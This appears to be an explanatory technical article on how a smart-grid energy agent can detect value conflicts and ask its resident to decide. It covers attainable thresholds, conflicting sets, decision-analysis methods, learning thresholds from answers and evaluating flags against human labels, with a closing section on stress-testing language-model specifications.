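When there are more than two values, it may not be obvious which standards are incompatible, and the resident will want to know. A set of values conflicts if no action meets the lowered thresholds for all of them. It is a *smallest conflicting set* if removing any one value ends the conflict. Each lowered threshold can be met on its own, so every smallest conflicting set contains at least two values.

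Suppose that there is an energy shortage, that the resident requires 0.6 on all four of the smart grid's values, and that the agent has three actions:

| Action | Well-being | Affordability | Equity | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on the local grid | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Buy from the national grid | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Go without | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All the thresholds are attainable, and some action satisfies every pair of values. For example, the agent can satisfy well-being and equity together by buying from the national grid. A program that checked only pairs would find no conflict, just as it could miss a conflict between three of the obligations of Dargasz's robot. But there are two smallest conflicting sets:

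- well-being, affordability and equity;
- well-being, equity and sustainability.

Well-being and equity are in both sets, so the resident can end the conflict by giving up either one. The agent then draws on the local grid if the resident gave up equity, or goes without electricity if the resident gave up well-being. The only other way to end the conflict is to give up both affordability and sustainability and buy from the national grid.

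Grandi and colleagues instead start with minimal contractions, the largest sets of values that the agent can satisfy together. Here, each of the three actions satisfies one of these sets. The values that a contraction leaves out form a smallest group that includes at least one member of every smallest conflicting set. The resident can use the contractions to see which values each option would satisfy, and the conflicting sets to see why no option satisfies them all.

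The agent can find the conflicting sets by noting which thresholds each action meets. A set conflicts if no action meets all the thresholds in it. Four values give 11 sets of two or more to check, and ten values give 1,013. Thirty values would give more than a billion, so an agent with dozens of values would need a better search method. The agent can also calculate a severity for each conflicting set and leave out those whose severity is within its tolerance, so it doesn't present a small error as a moral conflict.

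### Methods for targets that may be out of reach

Decision analysts have worked with unattainable targets for decades. In *reference-point optimisation*, a user states a desired level for each objective, called an aspiration level, and a program searches for an undominated option near those levels. Andrzej Wierzbicki, who developed the approach, showed in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (1979) that any set of aspiration levels can replace weights on the objectives, whether or not the levels are attainable.

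Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, describes an idealised organisation with a boss who sets aspiration levels and a staff who look for plans to meet them. If the levels are attainable with room to spare, the staff decide how to use the surplus according to their own preferences. If the levels are just attainable, the staff propose a plan that matches them exactly. If they are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can, and decide for themselves what counts as close so as not to bother the boss with questions. A moral agent needs a different rule for the last case. If the levels are out of reach because two values conflict, deciding what counts as close means deciding which value to compromise, and the resident may want to make that decision.

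The program measures closeness with an *achievement function*. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) gives the usual version for costs. For scores, it becomes

maxᵢ wᵢ[zᵢ − xᵢ(a)],

where zᵢ is the aspiration level for value i and wᵢ is its weight. With weights of 1, this is the worst gap in the definition of severity, except that severity uses the lowered thresholds. The difference matters for the two cases at the start. With the original thresholds as aspiration levels, the smallest worst gap is 0.55 for the shortfall and 0.2 for the conflict, so the shortfall looks more serious. With the lowered thresholds, the figures are 0 and 0.2.

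The achievement function could also choose an action when the resident is asleep. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, warns against comparing options only by their worst gap, because this can select one that is needlessly bad on another objective. For example, with lowered thresholds of (0.8, 0.75), actions that score (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9) both have a worst gap of 0.2, although the second is clearly better. The usual remedy is to add a tiny multiple of the sum of all the gaps, which breaks such ties in favour of the better action.

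Current work still uses aspiration levels that may be unattainable. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) interprets them as satisfactory targets. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes sessions in which the user sees the closest result and either accepts it or revises the levels. This process suits someone planning a project better than a resident whose agent acts at every step.

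A *constrained Markov decision process* is a model of an agent that pursues one objective while keeping other quantities within limits. If no behaviour satisfies all the limits, the problem is *infeasible*. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that few works deal with this case. Their algorithm detects infeasibility, finds the smallest shift in the limits that would make the problem solvable, and returns a behaviour that violates the limits as little as possible. It measures the shift by how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action, so a small shift need not mean a small loss on a moral value.

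They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent crossing a grid of 625 squares, 45 of them with obstacles. One constraint limited collisions, and another required the agent to make progress towards its destination. With a very strict limit on collisions, the problem was infeasible, and the agent mostly just avoided the obstacles. When they also tightened the progress constraint, the agent seemed to choose at random between a route that was not safe enough and wandering in a safe area.

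This looks like a conflict rather than a shortfall, since the agent could apparently have met either constraint by ignoring the other. The algorithm doesn't distinguish the two, because it finds a shift whenever the constraints can't be met together, whatever the cause. A designer could distinguish them by first checking whether each constraint can be met alone.

These models usually apply constraints to averages, so choosing at random can satisfy thresholds that no single action meets. Suppose two actions score (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and both thresholds are 0.7. Neither action is acceptable, but tossing a coin between them averages 0.75 on each value, which would satisfy a constrained decision process. The attainable-threshold test gives a conflict with a severity of 0.2. That seems right for a single decision, because one value will miss its threshold however the coin lands. Over many similar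 evenings, though, a resident might well accept alternating between the two actions.

In *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for all but the last. The agent treats any score above its threshold as equal to the threshold, and uses a lower-ranked objective only to break ties on the higher ones. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) applies this method to a simulated car.

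If the agent clips the scores on every value, including the last, a conflict can also be defined as a case where different rankings of the values lead to different clipped scores. If one action is best on every clipped value, every ranking leads to that action's clipped scores. Conversely, the value ranked first always gets its best clipped score, so if every ranking leads to the same scores, those scores are the best on all the values and there is no conflict. In the example with three actions, putting well-being first selects (0.9, 0.3), and putting equity first selects (0.3, 0.9). Neither ranking selects the compromise, (0.6, 0.6). In the example with two actions, both rankings select (0.9, 0.2), so the agent doesn't need to decide which value matters more.

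Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, make the related point that ranking doesn't matter when the agent can satisfy every constraint. When it can't, they suggest adding constraints in order of importance until the problem becomes infeasible. In the energy shortage, suppose the resident ranks equity first, then well-being, affordability and sustainability. The agent can satisfy the first two but not the first three, so it buys from the national grid and fails on affordability and sustainability. The resident might have preferred to be cold for an evening and satisfy the other three values, but can't choose that under a fixed ranking.

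The same paper contrasts absolute thresholds with *slack*, which is how far a result may fall below the best possible one. A traveller who wants to arrive within 30 minutes is setting a threshold, while one who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest is setting slack. A slack requirement can always be met, but it can be too strict when the options are good. If the best equity score is 0.95, a slack of 20% requires 0.76, even if the resident would be content with 0.6. The attainable-threshold test uses the absolute threshold when it is within reach and zero slack when it isn't. Allowing some slack in the second case would stop the test from raising flags over tiny differences.

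Tercan and Prabhu also explain why building thresholds into the learning itself is risky. Ordinary Q-learning relies on an equation that links the value of an action to the value of the best action afterwards, and this equation fails for ranked objectives with thresholds. Chaput's agent avoids the problem by applying thresholds only after learning the scores, although those scores may still be based on wrong assumptions about the agent's later behaviour.

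### Conflicts that the test still misses or misjudges

The attainable-threshold test restores the "can do each" clause but doesn't check whether one requirement overrides the other, so it would still classify easy cases like Plato's borrowed weapon as dilemmas. Severity can't rule these cases out, because it measures how far the options fall short of the thresholds rather than which requirement is more important.

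Symmetrical cases like Sophie's are a more serious problem, because the repair can make the result worse. Suppose an agent in her position has a single score for protecting life, with a threshold of 0.9. Saving either child scores 0.5, and refusing to choose scores 0. The original threshold test classifies this as a dilemma. The new test lowers the threshold to 0.5, which saving either child meets, so it classifies the case as only a shortfall, and the agent would pick a child without asking.

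With a separate score for each child, the options would score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If both thresholds were 1, the severity would be 1, the highest possible. But the designer would have to foresee whose claims might compete. An agent with only one score may be unable to tell a prohibition dilemma like Sophie's from a shortfall. For values as serious as protecting life, the agent should therefore ask a person about large shortfalls too.

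Other conflicts arise only over a whole course of action. At noon, an agent might find that selling the battery's energy meets the equity threshold, because it expects to give energy to the neighbours that evening. In the evening, it might keep the energy it had planned to give, to meet the well-being threshold. Both decisions pass the test, but the neighbours never get the energy that made the sale acceptable.

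An agent can also cause its own shortfalls. If it empties the battery at noon, the flat may be cold in the evening whatever it does then. The test will lower the threshold for well-being and find no conflict, although there was one at noon. Philosophers disagree about similar cases, such as a man who makes two promises knowing he can't keep both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some opponents of dilemmas accept that people can create dilemmas for themselves by doing wrong. Others hold that morality must still provide guidance on what to do now, however the situation arose. The new test fits the second view, since it covers only the actions still available. To find out whether the agent caused the shortfall, a designer could save the best attainable scores from earlier in the day and check whether the shortfall was avoidable at noon.

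## Setting thresholds with users and checking what is flagged

Both forms of the threshold test depend on numbers the resident must supply, and the smart grid needs four. Small changes to these numbers matter. In the earlier example with random scores, raising every threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the share of dilemmas from 5% to 31%.

People find these thresholds hard to choose. *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (Chaput, 2025) describes a 2024 questionnaire in which respondents read about the smart grid, set a threshold for each value and worked through four mock situations. They struggled with the amount of text and with giving percentages without a concrete situation to refer to.

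It is safer to start with high thresholds and lower them. A threshold that is too high makes the agent ask needless questions, but each question shows the resident which threshold to lower. If a threshold is too low, the agent decides without asking, so the resident may never notice the decision and has no question to show which threshold to raise.

How readily an agent should ask depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a missed dilemma. If these harms are c and m respectively, an agent that can estimate the probability of a real dilemma should ask whenever that probability is above c/(c + m). For example, if a missed dilemma is nine times as bad as a needless question, the agent should ask whenever the probability is above 10%.

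A designer could also show residents what the thresholds mean in practice, instead of giving them only abstract percentages. After a month, the agent could rerun the test on its saved scores and show that an equity threshold of 0.7 would have led to, say, three questions a week, and 0.8 to twenty. It should also show an example of an action that only just passes, because a resident who saw only the number of questions might choose a standard of fairness for its convenience.

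### Learning thresholds from answers

One respondent suggested inferring people's preferences from their choices. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* similarly proposes learning the thresholds from dilemmas that users have already settled. But a choice in a dilemma may show only which option the resident dislikes least. To learn a threshold, the agent also has to ask whether the resident would have been content for it to take that action without being asked.

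Suppose a resident gives four such answers about well-being and equity:

| Scores | Content? | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8) | Yes | The thresholds are at most 0.7 and 0.8 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | Yes | The equity threshold is at most 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | No | The equity threshold is above 0.5, since 0.8 is enough for well-being |
| (0.65, 0.9) | No | The well-being threshold is above 0.65, since 0.9 is enough for equity |

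The cautious estimate is the lowest accepted score on each value, here (0.7, 0.6). If the answers are consistent, this estimate is never below the true thresholds, so its errors lead only to unnecessary questions.

By a standard argument in learning theory, (m/ε) × ln(m/δ) answers about randomly chosen actions are enough, with m values, to ensure with probability 1 − δ that the agent wrongly rejects at most a share ε of such actions. For four values, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is about 175 answers. Choosing the questions well would reduce the number. If each answer halved the range in which a threshold could lie, five answers would narrow that range to about 0.03, so four values would take 20 answers. But each question needs an action that is clearly good enough on the other three values, and such an action may not exist.

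A single careless "yes" permanently lowers the estimate, which is dangerous because the agent may then accept actions the user would reject. The method also fails for someone who accepts either of two combinations, such as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.5), because a single list of thresholds can't express that. A later "no" to an action that meets the estimate would reveal the problem, and the agent could then split the thresholds into two lists. Chaput warns more generally that people often lie to themselves about ethics.

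Thresholds can also change after the agent has learned them. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passenger who hears of an emergency and accepts less comfort for more speed. Their agent uses one neural network to follow a sequence of changing preferences, which can include thresholds. In a simulated world of four rooms, it finished with an average satisfaction of 0.77 out of 1 across preferences sampled for testing, compared with 0.51 for the method it extends. In a harder task, both methods stayed at 0.27. The agent receives each new preference from the researchers, so the method helps it follow new thresholds but not discover them.

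*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) has an agent infer preferences that drift, and includes tasks with continuous control. But the agent infers weights, which don't show what a person would find good enough.

### When two dilemmas count as one

Even with good thresholds, an agent that treated every dilemma as new would be tiresome to use. A choice about energy use is much the same at 2:00 and 2:01 in the morning, though the observations differ slightly. At 7:00 the resident may want something else. Chaput therefore groups dilemmas into *contexts*, which are regions of situations where the user wants the agent to settle dilemmas with the same action.

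His first attempt grouped dilemmas into contexts using the typical situations, or prototypes, that the agent had already learned. Each of the five exploration profiles has its own map, which matches the current observations to one of its prototypes. The five prototype labels form a list such as (3, 1, 12, 44, 5), and two dilemmas with the same list belong to the same context. An advantage of this method is that dilemmas in the same context always have the same candidate actions with the same scores.

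The lists matched too rarely. With 144 prototypes per map, 10,000 steps produced 1,826 different lists, and 55% of them occurred only once. A resident would have answered about a thousand questions whose answers were never reused. Even when each map is fairly stable, two similar situations will often differ in at least one of the five labels. If each map independently gave them the same label 90% of the time, all five labels would match only 59% of the time.

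Chaput then tried AING, a clustering algorithm that groups data as they arrive. It adds each new dilemma to the nearest group if that group is close enough, and otherwise starts a new group. The early dilemmas were scattered across the range of observations, so the algorithm started many groups. By the time two similar dilemmas appeared, the distance threshold it had calculated was so strict that it separated them too. Chaput could have adjusted the distance formula to force fewer groups, but he feared that the resulting groups would mean nothing to the user.

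AING also uses one distance limit in every direction, so its groups are spheres, and tuning would not have fixed this problem. A minute's difference in time may not matter to a resident, but a fall in comfort from 50% to 49% may cross a threshold that matters to them. Chaput and colleagues add that designers can't choose the right distance measure beforehand, because users may disagree about which dilemmas are alike.

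In the design they adopted, the user draws the boundaries. When the agent meets a dilemma that no context covers, the user sets a lower bound bₖ and an upper bound Bₖ on each of the eleven observations and picks an action. The context covers a later situation if every observation oₖ satisfies

bₖ ≤ oₖ ≤ Bₖ.

The agent then repeats the chosen action whenever it finds a dilemma inside these bounds.

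Setting a range for each of eleven observations shrinks a context quickly. If the observations were independent and each range covered half of the usual values, the context would cover only 0.5¹¹ of situations, or about one in 2,000. To cover 4% of situations, each range would have to include about three-quarters of the usual values. The user therefore has to leave most of the ranges wide and know which few to narrow.

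The shape also causes smaller problems. A single range of hours can't run past midnight, so a resident who wants one rule from 22:00 to 4:00 needs two contexts. Two contexts can also overlap and prescribe different actions. A designer could let the newer one take priority or have the agent ask again, and asking is safer while there are few contexts.

Chaput and colleagues suggest that a clustering program could propose groups of dilemmas for the user to accept, reject, merge or split. That would save work while keeping the user involved in deciding which dilemmas are alike.

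### Reusing an answer

The guarantee that came with matching lists no longer holds when users draw the contexts, because the remembered action keeps its six amounts but its scores can vary within a context. Suppose a resident chooses an action that scores (0.7, 0.6) at 2:00. At 4:00, with the battery nearly empty, the same action scores (0.4, 0.6) and another scores (0.7, 0.7). If both situations are dilemmas in the same context, the agent repeats the resident's earlier choice even though the other action is now better on both values.

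A designer could prevent this by having the agent ask again when another action dominates the remembered one, or when the remembered action's scores have fallen by more than a set margin. The agent could instead remember a rule, such as "choose the action that is best for well-being". Chaput notes that a rule would still apply if the available actions changed, but would be harder for users to state. He suggests that an agent might eventually work out such rules from the user's choices.

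The number of options also affects how much work each answer takes. In Chaput and colleagues' trial, removing near-duplicates cut the average Pareto front from 16 actions to four. This filter compares the six amounts, so drawing 590 watt-hours counts as a duplicate of drawing 600 if the other amounts also match closely.

The number of options left can depend on the order of the comparisons. If three actions differ only in one amount, with values of 0.96, 0.98 and 1, the middle one is within 3% of both others, but those two are not within 3% of each other. Two options remain if the middle one is deleted first, but only one remains if it is kept and the other two are deleted.

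Some respondents to the questionnaire wanted to edit the actions as well as choose among them. That would undermine the scores, since the agent has no score for an action it has never tried. Chaput also points out that later decisions may depend on the agent having followed its plan.

The user does not have to answer immediately. If a dilemma arises at three in the morning, Chaput proposes that the agent take a default action and save the case for later. The user's answer then settles future cases of the same kind, but it comes too late to change the first one.

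### What the single-user trial tested

In the trial with one of the system's authors as the only user, the agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, about one every 240 steps. It recorded every dilemma, and the researchers later counted how many dilemmas each context had covered.

The first question came at the first step, when most observations still had default values such as zero. The author drew a context that covered only that step, but the next two contexts each covered hundreds of situations. Under the first grouping method, an agent would have needed an answer for each of the 1,826 lists, more than forty times the number the author gave.

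The trial shows that a person who understands all eleven observations can cover a long simulation with a few dozen answers. It doesn't show whether the agent can recognise a dilemma, because the agent flagged all 10,000 steps. A program that called everything a dilemma without looking at the scores would have asked for answers at the same steps. Chaput suspects that he set the thresholds too high. At least one of them may have been impossible to reach whatever the agent did, in which case many of the flags would mark shortfalls rather than conflicts.

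Nobody checked the reused answers either. The agent settled 9,958 steps by repeating an earlier choice, and the author may not have agreed with the choice every time. If the author had reviewed a random sample of 100 of these steps and approved them all, the true error rate would probably have been below 3%, which could still mean up to about 300 unwelcome actions.

Chaput planned a second experiment to test whether the agent's behaviour matched its user's preferences. Three simple programs would have taken the place of human users. The first, the flexible ecologist described earlier, protects the environment once a minimum of comfort is secure. The second, the "activist ecologist", reverses the priority and seeks comfort only among actions that are good enough for the environment. The third, the "contextualized budget" user, saves money by day and chooses comfort at night.

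No results for these three users appear to have been published. The thesis chapter defines them, but its results cover only the learned scores and the author's own trial. The later paper instead uses the twenty sets of random weights, which test whether the agent learned varied actions, not whether it follows a user. No title in Chaput's list of conference papers or in the publication list of Acceler-AI, the French project that continued this research, suggests that a paper contains the missing results.

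The experiment would still be worth running, because each synthetic user follows a known rule. A researcher could calculate what that user would choose at every step and count how often a reused answer differs. The budget user would be especially useful, because any context that spans day and night must sometimes give the wrong action. But testing with programs can't show whether people would recognise the flagged situations as dilemmas.

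Acceler-AI runs from 2023 to 2027, and its later work has mostly been on topics other than dilemma detection. Besides the 2026 method for changing preferences, the project lists a paper on capturing what stakeholders value and a postdoctoral position on norms for groups of learning agents. There is also a smart-grid case study on the difficulty of evaluating ethical alignment in LIRIS's summary of the doctoral thesis. None of these is described as a new test of dilemma detection.

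### Checking flags against people's judgements

The questionnaire offers the only published human judgements of the flags. Respondents said whether they agreed with how the system had classified each mock situation. Chaput reports 75 answers in favour of treating a situation as a dilemma and 17 against. One respondent who agreed wrote that they didn't trust an ethical evaluation in such a case, and one who disagreed wrote that they had other things to do.

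Four out of five is encouraging, but the respondents saw the system's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The figures also can't show how many dilemmas the test would miss over a year of ordinary days.

A proper check needs labels that don't depend on the agent. A resident would see a situation and its main options, without the agent's verdict, and answer two questions: "Would you want to decide this yourself?" and "Is any of these options good enough?" Answers to the first would show which dilemmas the agent missed and when it asked the resident needlessly. Answers to the second would show whether the thresholds match the resident's standards. A resident can answer "yes" to both, for instance when two acceptable actions differ greatly, and the threshold test can't detect such a case.

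The sample must include situations that the agent did not flag. Suppose an agent flags 2,000 of 10,000 steps, and a resident labels 100 of the flagged steps and 300 of the others, chosen at random. The resident wanted a say in 60 of the first group and 6 of the second. Scaled up to all the steps, this gives:

| | Resident wanted a say | Resident did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged it | 1,200 | 800 |
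| Agent did not | 160 | 7,840 |

The agent missed 160 of 1,360 dilemmas, or 12%. It needlessly flagged 800 of the 8,640 other situations, or 9%, and these made up 40% of its flags. Overall accuracy would be a poor summary because an agent that never flagged anything would have been right 86% of the time, compared with this agent's 90%, while missing every dilemma. Since answers are reused, the researcher should also count the questions that residents receive.

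Missing a dilemma is the more serious error, and it is harder to measure. Six cases in 300 steps are consistent with a true rate of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the agent may have missed between 5% and 22% of the dilemmas. The estimate would be even less precise if the 300 steps came from one week rather than from across a year, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

Labels also vary. The usual measure of agreement between labellers is *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

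kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two residents each want a say in 10% of situations and give the same answer in 85%. They would agree in 82% (0.1² + 0.9²) by chance, so kappa is 0.17. Such a low kappa could mean that the residents have different standards, which is expected under the threshold test, though for most detectors it would mean that the labels were bad.

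To tell these explanations apart, a researcher should have each resident label some situations twice, several weeks apart. If people often contradict themselves, no test can match their answers well. If they are consistent but differ from one another, the researcher can swap their thresholds and check whether the agent predicts Anna's labels better with her own thresholds than with Ben's. If it doesn't, the thresholds don't capture what is personal about her standards.

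The check should cover a range of thresholds. A researcher can raise and lower them all together and plot the share of missed dilemmas against the share of needless flags. The trial covers only one end of that curve, where no dilemma is missed and every moment without one is flagged. The researcher can use the same labels to compare the no-dominance test, the threshold test and the attainable-threshold test, and should also compare them with a crude rule, such as flagging every hour when the grid is short of energy. If the crude rule did as well, the learned scores would add nothing to detection.

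### Conflicts that language models disagree about

Collecting labels from residents is slow, so a designer might hope to borrow from recent studies of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These studies have produced hundreds of thousands of value conflicts.

The largest study tests *model specifications*, documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Variants that lean towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

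Zhang and colleagues had twelve models answer each request, then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each of two values. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six answers score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5.

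They then checked whether disagreement indicates faults in a specification. They had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification, and used the majority verdict.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
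| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

"All five fail" resembles the threshold test, because none of the answers meets the required standard. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the specification contradicts itself or is unclear, since varied answers under a clear specification should include at least one that passes. Disagreement makes this outcome over four times as likely, but it is still a weak detector, because even in the last row about 95% of the requests had at least one answer that passed. Disagreement narrows the search, but people still have to examine the flagged requests.

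The judges' verdicts were also uncertain. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for the three was 0.42, so nearly half of all verdicts would have matched by chance. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. Much of the difference came from how the judges read the specification's wording. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats this kind of test as informative because it shows where a specification lacks the detail to settle a trade-off, which is a different aim from finding out what troubles a person.

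Other researchers choose the conflicts from theory. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) starts from Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which arranges them in a circle with opposed motives, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. The study takes twelve pairs of values from the two main axes, four from one and eight from the other.

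Schwartz's theory fits the smart grid badly. Its value of universalism covers both social justice and care for nature, so equity and environmental sustainability should rarely conflict. They can conflict in the smart grid, because buying from the national grid spares the neighbours' supply but pollutes more. This conflict comes from where the power is generated rather than from opposed motives.

Written scenarios also describe a conflict that is already built in, whereas the agent has to find it in eleven numbers and 45 sets of amounts. Because Zhang and colleagues wrote every request to force a trade-off, their collection includes nothing like the uneventful evenings when an agent should stay silent. A chatbot's reply is also more or less self-contained, while an agent's use of the battery at noon changes its options at night. No written label shows whether a particular resident's boundary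 lies at 0.59 or 0.61.

Using disagreement to choose what people should look at first does carry over. A designer could describe logged situations in plain language and ask several language models which ones a resident would want to decide. Residents would then label the cases on which the models disagreed. They would also label a random sample of the rest, because the models can agree and still be wrong.

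The designer could also compare several energy agents. If agents trained on the same rewards from different random starts differ on whether a situation is a dilemma, their scores for that situation are probably unreliable, and more training may help. It won't resolve differences between well-trained agents that arise because their designers wrote the rules for equity differently, so somebody has to decide what equity requires.
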